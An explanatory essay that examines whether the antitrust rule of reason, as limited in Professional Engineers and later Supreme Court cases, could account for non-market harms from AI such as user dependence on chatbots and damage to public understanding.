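# Can a rule-of-reason test limited to economic effects account for non-market harms from AI?

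## What the rule of reason is and what counts as a non-market harm

The rule of reason is the test that United States courts apply to most business agreements that limit competition. A judge applying it examines the facts of the market and decides only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition there. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that courts applying the rule may not ask whether competition itself serves the public interest.

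Many of the harms attributed to AI have no price, such as a user's dependence on a chatbot or public confusion about plain facts. Courts, regulators and developers sometimes have to make an AI harm assessment, which is a formal judgment of whether an AI system's harms are acceptable. They could count only economic effects, as the Court did when it limited the rule of reason. An assessment with that limit is a confined test. How much of the unpriced harm such a test could account for depends partly on how the rule of reason works in antitrust law.

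### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first U.S. antitrust law, in 1890. Section 1, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), makes illegal "[e]very contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony. Corporations can be fined up to $100 million, and individuals can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. In practice, most enforcement is civil. According to a guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair competition, prosecutors typically limit criminal cases to clear and intentional violations, and private parties harmed by a violation can sue for triple damages.

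Read literally, section 1 would ban most commerce. A restraint is an agreement or practice that limits how firms compete, and almost any contract does that to some degree. When a bakery promises a year's flour orders to one mill, other mills can no longer compete for them. The Supreme Court said in *Professional Engineers* that the section "cannot mean what it says", because a literal reading would outlaw the whole body of private contract law, which competitive markets need to function. The Court was following Justice Louis Brandeis, who had observed in an earlier case that every agreement concerning trade restrains someone. The FTC notes that two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense, but may well do so lawfully.

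Since a 1911 case against Standard Oil, judges have dealt with the problem by reading "restraint of trade" to mean *undue* restraint. In *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), the Supreme Court repeated the settled view that section 1 outlaws only unreasonable restraints. Congress did not define "unreasonable" and expected the courts to work out its meaning case by case.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

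Some types of agreement are illegal per se, that is, whatever their effects in the particular case and whatever the parties' reasons. The standard examples are agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, for which the law allows no defence or justification, according to the FTC guide. Nearly all per se offences are "horizontal", meaning that the parties compete with each other.

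The shortcut depends on courts' experience with a type of restraint. In *American Express* the Supreme Court described per se offences as restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", which makes a full inquiry unnecessary. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about pay for college athletes, the Court wrote that judges should not treat a type of restraint as a per se offence until they have considerable experience with it and can predict with confidence that it would fail a full inquiry in almost every instance. The Court noted that economists have sometimes needed decades to understand why a business practice works.

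Most other restraints fall under the rule of reason, including almost every "vertical" agreement between firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and a shop. Some cases need much less analysis than others. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a moving-company joint venture with about 6 per cent of its market, which could win approval almost at once because the firms with the other 94 per cent would take any business it gave up. The Court added that sports teams may obviously agree on how many players take the field, because without such an agreement there is no game to sell.

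Per se illegality and the rule of reason are both ways of judging an agreement's effect on competition. They differ in how much evidence a court hears before it decides. A court applying either one does not judge how wicked the agreement is or weigh its good and bad effects in general.

### The three steps

Under the rule of reason, the burden of proof shifts back and forth between the two sides, in a sequence that *American Express* sets out and *Alston* repeats.

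The challenger must first prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. It can do this directly by showing that output fell, prices rose or quality declined. It can also do this indirectly by showing market power, the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output, along with some evidence that the restraint harms competition.

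*American Express* shows how demanding this is. The federal government and several states had sued the card company over contract terms that stopped shops from steering customers towards cards with lower fees. They proved that the fees charged to shops had gone up, but five of the nine justices thought this insufficient. The majority reasoned that a card network sells a single product, the transaction, to a shop and a cardholder at the same moment, and that a higher fee for the shop may pay for better rewards for the cardholder. The challengers therefore had to show that card transactions as a whole cost more than they would in a competitive market, that their number had fallen, or that the terms had stifled competition in some other way. The number of transactions had grown by 30 per cent between 2008 and 2013. Because the challengers had not made the required showing, the company did not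 have to justify the terms.

Most rule-of-reason challenges fail because the challenger does not show a substantial anticompetitive effect. Professors who filed a brief in *Alston* counted 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977 and found that the challenger lost 809 of them (90 per cent) on this ground. The Supreme Court cited the figure as a sign that proving such an effect is not a slight burden.

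If the challenger succeeds, the defendant may offer a procompetitive justification, a defence that the restraint improves competition, for instance through better products or better-informed buyers. In *Alston* the defendant was the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), the body that runs American college sport. Its rules capped what colleges could give their athletes, and it barely disputed that the caps held down pay. It argued that amateur sport is a distinct product, so the caps gave viewers more choice. The trial judge found the evidence for this thin. The NCAA's only economic expert on consumer demand had interviewed people the defence lawyers chose for him instead of using any standard measure of demand. Still, the judge accepted that a limit on payments unrelated to education might help viewers tell college players from professionals.

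In court, amateurism counted only to the extent that it changed what viewers wanted to watch, though many people value it for its own sake or for what it does for students. The NCAA also asked for leniency because higher education is an important non-commercial goal, but the Supreme Court refused.

A defendant who proves a benefit can still lose if the challenger shows that a substantially less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit. The athletes showed this for part of the rules. The trial judge thought nobody would mistake a graduate scholarship, paid tutoring or an internship for a professional salary, so the association could stop capping those without losing anything viewers cared about. The caps on pay unrelated to education survived. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment but added that firms need not find the *least* restrictive means, since a skilled lawyer can nearly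 always imagine a less restrictive one, and that the steps are not a "rote checklist".

*Alston* also left open whether courts may trade a loss of competition in one market against a gain in another. The caps hurt athletes in the labour market, while the supposed benefit went to viewers in the entertainment market. The American Antitrust Institute, an outside group, argued that courts should not make this trade, but neither party took up the point and the Court expressed no view on it. So it is somewhat uncertain which effects count, even among plainly economic ones.

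### Non-market harm, externality and diffuse harm

A non-market harm is a loss that prices do not reflect, such as distress, dependence or a less informed public. It is easily confused with an externality, which is a cost or benefit to people outside the transaction that causes it, and with a diffuse harm, which is small for each person but large in total.

The three overlap but are not the same. If a cartel overcharges ten million customers by a few cents each, the harm is diffuse, but it is entirely in the price, and antitrust courts deal with it routinely. If smoke from a factory lowers the value of the houses next door, the harm is an externality, but an estate agent could estimate the loss in money.

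Suppose a man pays a monthly subscription for a companion chatbot, talks to it for hours each night and within a year has stopped seeing his friends. This is a wellbeing harm, meaning damage to a user's mental health, relationships or satisfaction with life. No price reflects it, since the subscription costs the same as before and he may gladly renew it. His friends' loss is an externality, but his own is not, because he is the customer. His own loss is also not diffuse, because it is large for him.

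Harm to public epistemics, a society's shared ability to find out what is true and reason about it together, tends to look different. Suppose a popular AI assistant gives slightly slanted answers about whether a region's drinking water is safe. Each of several million users becomes slightly less informed, and few would notice or complain. These users then vote, and argue with neighbours who have never used the assistant. The harm has no price, it is diffuse, and much of it falls on people who bought nothing. Both kinds of concern predate today's chatbots. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) listed digital addiction and disinformation among the concerns that AI development had raised.

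The mention of externalities in antitrust opinions does not necessarily mean that the inquiry extends to people outside the market. The majority in *American Express* defended the company's contract terms partly because they "stem negative externalities in the credit-card market". The justices were referring to a shop that talks a customer out of using a card at the till and so weakens the customer's expectation that the card will be welcome. That cost falls on cardholders, merchants and the network, who all participate in the market before the court, unlike the neighbours in the drinking-water example.

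### Three separate questions

Limiting the rule of reason to economic effects can raise three questions about non-market harms from AI, and the answer to one does not answer the others.

Suppose several developers agree to remove a feature that keeps lonely users talking, customers who liked it sue, and the developers argue that their agreement prevents harm. Brundage and colleagues, who discussed *Professional Engineers* in relation to cooperation between AI laboratories, reported that courts have consistently rejected this type of defence, whether it appeals to safety or to some other public policy. They also stressed that rivals may lawfully collaborate where the benefits are procompetitive, as when they share know-how or make a new product possible. The issue reached a federal court in California in September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*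 (Huamani, 2026) reports that paying subscribers sued the four companies over an alleged deal to slow AI development.

Section 1 would not apply to a developer that shipped the feature on its own, without an agreement, because it covers only concerted activity, as the law-firm practice note *Sherman Act Section 1 Fundamentals* explains. Other antitrust provisions, including the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization, govern a firm that acts alone. Even if several firms had agreed to ship the feature, a challenger alleging a non-market harm would still have to begin by proving lower output, higher prices, worse quality or some other injury to competition, and a feature that people find hard to stop using may well increase output.

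Limiting the test to economic effects can therefore either help or hurt firms. Developers who agree to prevent non-market harm lose their best defense, while a developer who causes such harm faces less legal risk. Calling the limit "pro-business" or "anti-business" probably overlooks one of these situations.

A separate question is whether an AI harm assessment outside antitrust should borrow the limit. *Professional Engineers* does not bind a regulator deciding whether a product may stay on sale or a developer deciding whether to release a model, because neither is applying the Sherman Act. The Court confined the rule of reason because it understood Congress to have already decided in favor of competition, and a legislature may not have made any comparable decision about chatbots. Borrowing the limit therefore has to be justified on other grounds, such as whether economic effects are easier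 to prove, and weighed against what it would leave out.

Proposals differ on how wide the test should be. One is to keep it narrow, so that judges weigh only effects on competition and leave other harms to legislatures and other bodies of law. Another is to count wellbeing harm within the existing test as a loss of product quality, on the reasoning that a customer who gets a worse product at the same price has in effect paid more. A third is to widen the test to include social effects as well as economic ones. A fourth is to drop the economic test and directly assess how an AI system affects its users and the public.

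## What the Supreme Court decided in Professional Engineers

The limit that these proposals would keep, loosen or drop comes from a dispute over how engineers bid for work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a U.S. membership body, had a code of ethics that forbade members to compete on price for clients. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended the ban before the U.S. Supreme Court as a protection against badly designed buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act made it irrelevant whether the ban protected anyone, so it did not decide that question.

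### The ban on competitive bidding

The society adopted the rule, section 11(c) of its code, in 1964. It barred engineers from giving a client any estimate that would let the client compare engineers on price before choosing one, whether in dollars, days of labour or a percentage of the construction cost. The client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing a fee. If the two could not agree, the client could drop the engineer and start again with another. An engineer whose client insisted on bids had to withdraw.

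The government sued the society in 1972, claiming that its members had agreed to suppress price competition among themselves. It did not accuse the society of setting fees, and the society did not set them. In *United States v. National Soc. of Professional Engineers* (1974), Judge John Lewis Smith of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described how the society policed the agreement. It wrote to clients it suspected of seeking bids, helped state societies investigate members, and urged members not to offer their services when at least one federal agency tried to switch to competitive bidding. Smith saw no evidence of significant defections from the agreement.

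The ban had exceptions. Until 1968 members could bid on foreign projects where local law or practice required it, under the "When-in-Rome" clause. From 1972 they could quote prices for research and development. Lee Loevinger, the society's lawyer, defended the research exception at oral argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). He told the U.S. Supreme Court that manufacturers test a prototype before the public uses the product, but that nobody can test a building that way before people move in.

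### The safety defence and the evidence for it

The society claimed that price competition would do two kinds of damage, the first to the client's budget. An efficient structure takes more work to design than a wasteful one, so an engineer who had won a job with a low fee would have reason to skimp on the design. The U.S. Supreme Court put engineering fees at about 5 per cent of construction costs, while the engineer's decisions about systems and equipment accounted for 50 to 80 per cent. If a building costs $10 million to construct and the usual fee is $500,000, a bidder who cuts the fee by a fifth saves the client $100,000. But if the hurried design wastes 2 per cent of the construction budget, the client loses $200,000.

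The society argued that public safety would also suffer, because clients would hire the lowest bidder regardless of skill and some of the resulting structures would hurt people. In *Brief for Petitioner*, Loevinger and Michaelson (1977) argued on the society's behalf that a court must consider public safety whenever a Sherman Act case involves it.

The society's main witness on the point was an executive of a company that insured more than 60 per cent of the country's professional engineers and architects. By Loevinger's account, the executive had investigated over 17,500 malpractice claims and found a high correlation between claims and jobs awarded by bidding. The company eventually refused malpractice cover where it had evidence that an engineer had won the job by bidding. New claims were arriving at ten a day, and on average more than one involved the injury or death of a member of the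 public.

Howard Shapiro, who argued for the government, replied that the testimony showed that engineering affects safety, but not that competitive bidding creates danger. One of the insurer's examples was a building collapse at Bailey's Crossroads in Virginia. According to the testimony, builders had removed the concrete supports too early, which was a construction error, and the record did not show whether the engineers had competed for the job. Government lawyers had asked the society's engineers for specific cases in which attention to price had made a structure less safe, and the engineers could not give any. Shapiro also cited a federal commission on procurement, which had found no objective evidence that price competition threatened safety.

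A correlation in an insurer's files would be hard to interpret, because clients who choose an engineer on price may also economise on materials and supervision. But a trial judge could have heard both sides and made a finding. Smith declined to, because he thought the ban tampered with the price structure of engineering fees on its face, which made the inquiry unnecessary. The court of appeals agreed that the ban was illegal whatever its benefits, though it narrowed his injunction. Loevinger complained to the justices that the government was arguing that a court should not consider the evidence at all, not just that it was false. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether Smith should have considered it.

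### Why the Court refused to look

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not allow every reasonable argument for a restraint. Judges applying it look at the restraint's "impact on competitive conditions".

His oldest example was *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, an English case of 1711. The seller of a bakery had promised the buyer not to open a competing one in the same area for a limited time. The judges upheld the promise even though it kept a possible competitor out of the market. Without such promises, a bakery would be harder to sell, and people would have less reason to build one up. The promise was therefore justified by its long-run benefit to trade and competition. By contrast, when railways argued in the 1890s that their industry worked better under joint rates than under competition, the Court rejected the argument. Stevens wrote that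 an industry with such an argument should take it to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

The society said that bidding would push fees down and tempt engineers into inferior work. Stevens reasoned that this defence works only if the ban keeps fees up, so the society was conceding the effect on competition that the government had to prove and asking the Court to approve of it.

Justice Stevens accepted that competition may lead some suppliers to sell defective products. He also accepted that a buyer might reasonably care more about quality, including safety, than about a lower fee, and that an engineer might reasonably refuse to name a price before understanding the job. He thought the society had amply documented these points. But it had made the choice for every customer in the market, when each buyer and engineer could have acted on these reasons independently.

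In the Brooks Act of 1972, Congress had chosen to have federal agencies select engineers by competence first and negotiate the fee afterwards, much as the society wanted every buyer to do. Loevinger thought this showed the ban was reasonable. Stevens answered that one buyer's decision to forgo price competition does not entitle sellers to impose it on all other buyers.

The Court rejected an exception for safety because too many products are dangerous. Stevens listed cars, drugs, foods, aircraft components and heavy equipment, and wrote that exempting such goods would amount to repealing the statute. During oral argument, a justice had raised a similar point by asking Loevinger whether computer makers could agree not to compete if their customers did not understand computers, and Loevinger replied that computers were different.

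The ruling rests on an assumption, which Stevens attributed to Congress, that customers who can choose among rival offers will get better quality, service, safety and durability as well as lower prices. Stevens accepted that there might be exceptions, but he held that the statute bars courts from asking "whether competition is good or bad". Under this reasoning, even overwhelming proof that bidding was dangerous would not have changed the result.

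The society could still pursue safety by other means. The court of appeals had invited it to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, and Stevens approved. He added in a footnote that courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety, as long as they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability.

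Lawyers have disagreed about which test the Court was applying. *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), an article in NSPE's magazine, treats the decision as a per se condemnation that foreclosed the rule of reason. Stevens did write that nobody needed an elaborate study of the industry to see the harm in the ban. But he also said that the society had to justify the ban "under the Rule of Reason", and he rejected its justification because it was of a kind the rule does not recognise. This makes the decision more important for non-market harms, because merely putting bidding bans on the per se list would have left open what counts in the much larger group of cases that get a full inquiry.

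### Goldfarb's footnote and the separate opinions

The society's best precedent was footnote 17 of *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a case in which the Supreme Court had held that a minimum fee schedule for lawyers violated section 1. In the footnote, the Court cautioned that it would be unrealistic to treat professions as interchangeable with other businesses. Because of their "public service aspect", a practice that would be illegal elsewhere might need different treatment. The Court had then sent the engineers' case back to Judge Smith to reconsider in light of *Goldfarb*, and he had reinstated his judgment.

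Stevens wrote that competition among professionals may work differently from competition among other businesses, and that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" that competition. A rule against lying to clients could be lawful on that basis. But he did not read the footnote as a broad exemption that let a profession weigh competition against the public good.

All eight justices who took part agreed that the society had violated the Act, but only five, including Stevens, signed the part of the opinion that defines the rule of reason. Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, refused to sign it because he thought the majority had defined the rule too narrowly. He wrote that some ethical rules are important to a profession even though they reduce competition more than trivially. For example, a medical association's minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors, and a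 bar association's limits on soliciting clients in person may reduce price competition. He added that the Court had not always been so strict even with ordinary businesses, citing *Appalachian Coals*, a Depression-era case in which it had let coal producers sell through a joint agency.

Blackmun thought that the Court could decide the case without settling whether benefits other than competition ever count, because even if they did, the engineers' ban was much broader than its purpose required. It was meant to stop engineers from bidding before they understood a project, but it also covered engineers who knew exactly what the client wanted. Late in the Supreme Court argument, Byron White had described a client who calls in two engineers, talks with them until both understand the project, and then asks each for a proposal. Loevinger conceded that the code forbade this.

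Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed that the ban was illegal and dissented only from the remedy. The injunction barred the society from stating in its official policies that competitive bidding was unethical, and Burger believed the First Amendment protected such a statement. The majority compared the order to one that stops price fixers from discussing prices. It noted the government's assurance that the society could still try to influence legislation, so its members could keep making their safety argument to Congress.

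### Why "economic but not social" is a poor summary

The ruling is often summarized as letting courts weigh a restraint's economic consequences but not its social ones. The NSPE article comes close to this when it faults the Court for ignoring "noneconomic benefits". The closest wording in the case itself came from the government's lawyer, Shapiro, and Stevens did not adopt it. Shapiro told the justices that the rule of reason means balancing effects for and against competition, "not all kinds of social considerations".

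Two of his footnotes might seem to support the summary. In footnote 16 he wrote that "the emphasis is on economic conceptions", but he was describing the Court's 1911 opinion in *Standard Oil*. The footnote also quotes a 1955 report in which a committee of the Attorney General called it obsolete to argue that monopoly would be "socially preferable" to competition in a particular industry. The committee's examples were high fixed costs and cut-throat competition, both economic arguments. Footnote 18 follows Stevens's statement that Congress had already made the policy decision in favour of competition, but it only lists further reading.

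The outcome does not fit the summary either. The society's claim about construction budgets was economic. If it was right, paying engineers less raised clients' total costs, a loss that could be measured in money. The Court gave that argument no more weight than the argument about safety. The railways' argument about joint rates was also economic.

Saving jobs would not justify a restraint either. Suppose two steelmakers agree to keep prices up so that neither has to close a plant. The wages they save are an economic benefit, but a court would not accept them as a justification, because the agreement saves them by suppressing competition. Workers are protected when employers agree to hold down pay, as the athletes were in *Alston*, because that harms competition for labour. The inquiry also excludes most externalities, even financial ones. If a badly designed bridge collapses on a passing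 motorist, the hospital bill and lost earnings are financial losses, but Stevens would not have weighed them in favour of the ban.

The rule also covers some things that nobody pays for separately. Stevens lists quality, service, safety and durability among the benefits customers get from competition, so a challenger can argue that a restraint made any of them worse. The ability to compare offers matters too. The engineers' ban was objectionable largely because it kept clients from finding out what different engineers would charge.

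Whether an effect counts depends on how it comes about. A loss of safety counts when it results from rivals no longer competing over safety, but rivals cannot justify an agreement to compete less by saying that competition makes the product unsafe. The society therefore could not defend its agreement by relabelling safety as quality, even though antitrust courts care about quality. Anyone who wants to bring wellbeing harm into the test as a loss of quality has to show that the product got worse and that the loss is connected to competition.

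### The later cases

The Court has kept to this distinction even when the excluded benefit was serious. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists agreed to withhold patients' X-rays from insurers, who wanted to see them before paying for treatment. The dentists said that an X-ray alone is a poor basis for a diagnosis and that insurers would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court saw this as another version of the engineers' argument that customers who get the information they want will make dangerous choices, and rejected it for that reason. It also found no evidence that patients had suffered.

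The FTC had not proved that the dentists' agreement made dental care more expensive. The Court condemned it anyway, because the dentists had jointly refused to supply something their customers wanted and a competitive market would probably have provided. A loss of information can therefore be a competitive harm even if prices don't rise. The decision is of limited help with public epistemics because the insurers were customers in the market, knew what they were missing, and were denied it by an agreement among rivals. All three conditions may be absent when a popular AI assistant slightly misinforms the public.

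The hardest case for the majority's approach was *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, refused new cases until the city paid them more. The city gave in and raised their hourly rate from $30 in court and $20 out of court to $35 for both. Stevens, again writing for the Court, assumed for the sake of argument that the old rates had been unreasonably low, that defendants now had better lawyers, and that the city would not have acted without the boycott. He still held the boycott illegal, because judging the social value of a price-fixing agreement was not the Court's task. The Court treated the boycott as illegal per se, so it did not conduct a rule-of-reason inquiry. But few non-market benefits are weightier than a competent defence for someone facing prison, and this one did not change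 the outcome.

The Supreme Court was more receptive to an argument about protecting the public in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association restricted how its members could advertise discounts and the quality of their work, and said that it wanted to prevent misleading claims. By five votes to four, the Court held that the court of appeals had condemned the restrictions after too brief an analysis. The majority reasoned that patients find it hard to judge dental work, so limits on misleading advertising might help them compare dentists and might improve competition overall. Unlike the engineers, who had claimed that clients would choose badly if they knew the prices, the dentists claimed that patients would choose better if fewer advertisements misled them. The rule of reason can accommodate that claim if the evidence supports it. Some lower courts have further widened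 the range of claims they will consider, as in *United States v. Brown University*, a 1993 appeal about student aid.

The Court cited the engineers' and trial lawyers' cases together when it refused the NCAA leniency in *Alston*. It treated both as requests for special treatment of restraints that serve social goals other than competition, and it regularly turns such requests down. As the NSPE article notes, the Court directed the colleges to Congress, as Stevens had directed the engineers. Congress has sometimes agreed to such requests. For example, it exempted joint operating agreements between newspapers in order to keep independent editorial voices alive in cities that might otherwise have lost one. Stevens listed this exemption in 1978. Competition law thus accounts for this benefit to public debate through a statute that applies only to newspapers.

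*United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) predates the engineers' case and arose under a different statute, the Clayton Act, which governs mergers. Two of Philadelphia's largest banks wanted to merge, arguing that a bigger bank could compete with New York banks for large loans and would help the region's economy develop. The Court refused to let gains in one market excuse a loss of competition in another. It reasoned that otherwise every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader. It added that no merger that substantially lessens competition is saved by "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits", which rules out economic benefits as well as social ones.

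It is uncertain how far the bank case governs agreements under section 1. The Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972) when it ruled against small supermarket chains that had divided territories to compete better with national chains, but it left the question open in *Alston*. If courts eventually allow a benefit in one market to offset harm in another, it will still have to be a benefit to competition.

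### What changes when the rule is borrowed

In most of these cases, the limit worked against defendants who had restrained competition and wanted credit for some good that the restraint did. Judges refused to count that good and protected competition. Challengers cannot rely on non-market effects either, but the Court developed the limit mainly to answer defences.

An AI harm assessment, by contrast, usually concerns a product that a developer wants to release or keep selling, and distress, dependence and public confusion are raised as reasons against it. If the assessor may not count these harms, the case against the product weakens while most of the case for it remains. The limit that stopped the engineers from restricting a market would then help a developer keep a harmful product on sale.

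Suppose a regulator is assessing a companion chatbot. The chatbot gives subscribers $40 million a year in value beyond what they pay, but it also causes $10 million in therapy bills and missed work. Some other users become lonelier without seeing a therapist or missing work. A regulator who counts only economic effects would calculate a net benefit of $30 million, even if the number of these users doubled.

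Even that regulator is using a wider test than the one Stevens described, because therapy bills are economic but are not effects on competition. Under the limit the Court set, the $10 million would not count either. The regulator would ask only whether the chatbot promotes or suppresses competition, and a new product from a new firm would normally pass, since it gives customers another choice. A test based on the holding of *Professional Engineers* would therefore leave out more harm than one based on the popular summary of the case.

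The Court's suspicion of the engineers does not easily apply to people who report harms from AI either. Engineers stood to earn more if judges believed them about the dangers of low fees. A user who reports having become dependent on a chatbot usually has no such stake. Some people who warn about AI do have one, such as therapists or publishers who are losing customers to it. An assessor should check their evidence with some care, a step that Judge Smith skipped in the engineers' case.

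The borrowed limit would also exclude benefits of AI that have no price, as when a free assistant comforts a widower or explains a ballot measure to a voter. It would therefore not always favour deployment, since the test could count against a product that had such benefits but also large economic costs. But an assessment of harm generally depends on what someone can show against the product, so a product with no harm that the test counts can pass without any benefit that it counts.

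## The case for keeping the test narrow

Lawyers who defend a narrow rule of reason argue that antitrust courts and agencies are the wrong bodies to deal with non-market harms, and that a test that tried to cover them would get worse at protecting competition. They know the narrow test leaves these harms out, and few of them think the harms are unimportant. Their arguments are about antitrust, not about whether an AI product should stay on sale, and some depend on features that only antitrust has.

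### The consumer welfare standard

Most of these defenders also hold that antitrust law has a single goal, consumer welfare. Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2023), in *Wither the Consumer Welfare Standard?*, described that goal as efficient markets that deliver lower prices and better products to consumers. The Supreme Court took up the phrase in 1979, a year after the engineers' case. The engineers' ruling limits courts to considering effects on competition, while the consumer welfare standard is a view of what competition is for, but in practice they exclude much the same things. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026) compared the standard with a rival under which courts protect competition, and found more overlap than people usually acknowledge.

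Hovenkamp (2023), in *The Slogans and Goals of Antitrust Law*, pointed out that courts look at whether output fell or prices rose and never measure welfare itself. He would define the goal as the highest output a market can sustain, counting quality and innovation as well as quantity. He also criticized Robert Bork, the scholar most associated with the standard, for finding gains in "consumer welfare" even where output had fallen sharply and prices had risen.

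A defender of the narrow goal can also want tougher enforcement. In *Antitrust Law and Its Critics*, Melamed (2020) wanted antitrust to keep its "singular focus on economic welfare" but thought courts had often given challengers an almost impossible burden of proof, citing *American Express* as an example.

Some defenders have explicitly excluded harm to public debate. In a 2019 article that Weinstein (2026) quotes, Melamed and Nicolas Petit wrote that the antitrust laws are not intended to prevent "noneconomic harms such as harm to the political process".

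### Who should trade competition against other goods

Stevens told the engineers to take their case to Congress, and the standard's defenders respond the same way to people who want antitrust to serve other social aims. Ginsburg wrote that if inequality, wages or political influence need regulating, that is a job for the tax authority, a wage control board and the people who enforce ethics codes for politicians, respectively. He accused President Biden's antitrust appointees of trying to use antitrust to achieve what they had failed to get through legislation. Hovenkamp added that the antitrust statutes use economic terms, and that goals such as justice and fairness have never had broad support in antitrust.

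This argument is weaker than it looks, because Congress wrote the Sherman Act so vaguely that judges have made most of antitrust law. Melamed accepted that Congress had in effect delegated much of its lawmaking power to judges, and that the debate over what Congress intended is not entirely settled. He based his case instead on what would happen if judges took on more goals.

His main point was that judges would have no method for weighing political power or inequality against economic welfare, or even a common unit for measuring them. Suppose several developers agree to limit companion chatbots to an hour a day. The agreement weakens competition enough to cost each subscriber $2 a month, but it also leads one subscriber in ten to see more of their friends. A judge allowed to count both effects would have to put a dollar value on that extra time with friends. Another judge could choose a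 different figure and reach the opposite result, and neither would have made a legal error.

Courts find it hard to weigh economic effects against each other, and Melamed observed that they rarely do so, whatever they say about balancing. They usually find that the conduct did no harm, that it had no benefit, or that the firm could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way. In *Alston*, for example, the athletes won on scholarships and tutoring by showing that a less restrictive rule would keep viewers just as happy. Under a wider test, judges would have to do an even harder kind of weighing than the one they already avoid.

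Judges would also have little specialist knowledge to draw on. Antitrust law covers almost every industry, from chatbots to cement, and hundreds of generalist trial judges apply it.

Ginsburg made a similar objection to wellbeing. The law professor Maurice Stucke had argued in 2011 that if promoting wellbeing is antitrust's ultimate goal, it has to cover health, social connections and civic engagement as well as income. Stucke also wanted competition policy not to deter compassion and personal relationships. Ginsburg asked rhetorically how enforcers would measure compassion, but he did not discuss the surveys psychologists use to measure loneliness or satisfaction with life. His point about trade-offs does not depend on the answer, because an enforcer with a good measure of loneliness would still have to decide how large a reduction in loneliness justifies a higher price.

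### Whether firms could predict the result

Melamed thought antitrust does most of its good outside court, by deterring harmful conduct without scaring firms away from useful conduct. Two federal agencies, fifty states and anyone injured by a violation can enforce it. If all of them could invoke any social aim, a firm would struggle to know in advance what was legal. Ginsburg expected that cautious firms would then drop useful projects, while bold ones would build market power and rely on political allies for protection.

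Ginsburg and Melamed also feared favouritism. Ginsburg argued that a congressman's call cannot make a harmful merger good for consumers, but that an agency free to add "some effect on wages or localism" could justify any outcome. Melamed expected the powerful to benefit most from such a regime, including at the expense of the people the wider goals were meant to help. Hovenkamp thought non-economic goals "invariably fall apart when forced to make specific rules" and usually end up protecting small firms from more efficient ones.

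In *Regulating Beyond the Rule of Reason*, MacLeod (2023) cites the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which let the FTC pursue sellers for giving some buyers better discounts than others, without proof of harm to competition. The agency enforced the act for decades, which by MacLeod's account raised prices and cost consumers billions of dollars. Official enforcement had largely stopped by the end of the 1980s. This history is good evidence that protecting competitors from discounts is expensive, but much weaker evidence about a rule against manipulative chatbot features, because such a rule need not raise anyone's prices.

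The rule of reason is not very predictable either. In 2015 the FTC promised to follow a similar framework when it used its separate power over unfair methods of competition. A new majority withdrew the promise in 2021, complaining that the rule of reason had led to unwieldy proceedings, soaring costs and inconsistent outcomes. Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson dissented, arguing that if the agency pursued other goals, it would be tempted to favour special interests that gain from weaker competition.

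Even people who want to keep the rule of reason admit that it creates uncertainty. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026) called the analysis "expensive, time-consuming, and often unpredictable" in comments that asked the agencies for clearer guidance on collaboration between rivals and for safe harbours for firms with small market shares. Petit and Radic (2024), in *The Superiority of the Consumer Welfare Standard*, conceded that hard economic evidence creates uncertainty, but thought it worthwhile because it reduces two kinds of mistake: condemning an agreement that leaves consumers no worse off, and acquitting a firm because nobody can directly show that it limited competition.

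Defenders of the narrow test therefore have to show that a wider test would be less predictable. They probably can, since a wider test would add new uncertainties to the existing ones. But the narrow test is predictable partly because challengers nearly always lose, and that kind of predictability helps defendants more than the people they have harmed.

### Safety as a cover for collusion

Ginsburg expected that if competition authorities considered environmental aims, firms would rush to ask for permission to collaborate. Some would be sincere, and others would want to profit from conduct that antitrust law currently prevents. His example was a 1999 European Commission decision that let washing machine makers agree to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient models. He called the approval a lapse, though he offered no evidence that the manufacturers had a hidden motive.

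AI developers now face the same suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in September for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. A week later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations, though he said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Critics of the large AI companies are also suspicious, and Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

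None of this proves what the companies want, because a developer that sincerely fears its own technology could make the same request as one that wants to stop smaller rivals catching up. Under a narrow test, the judge doesn't have to tell them apart. The engineers, for example, lost without any court finding that they were insincere. But a narrow test condemns sincere agreements along with cynical ones.

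### The Chamber of Commerce survey

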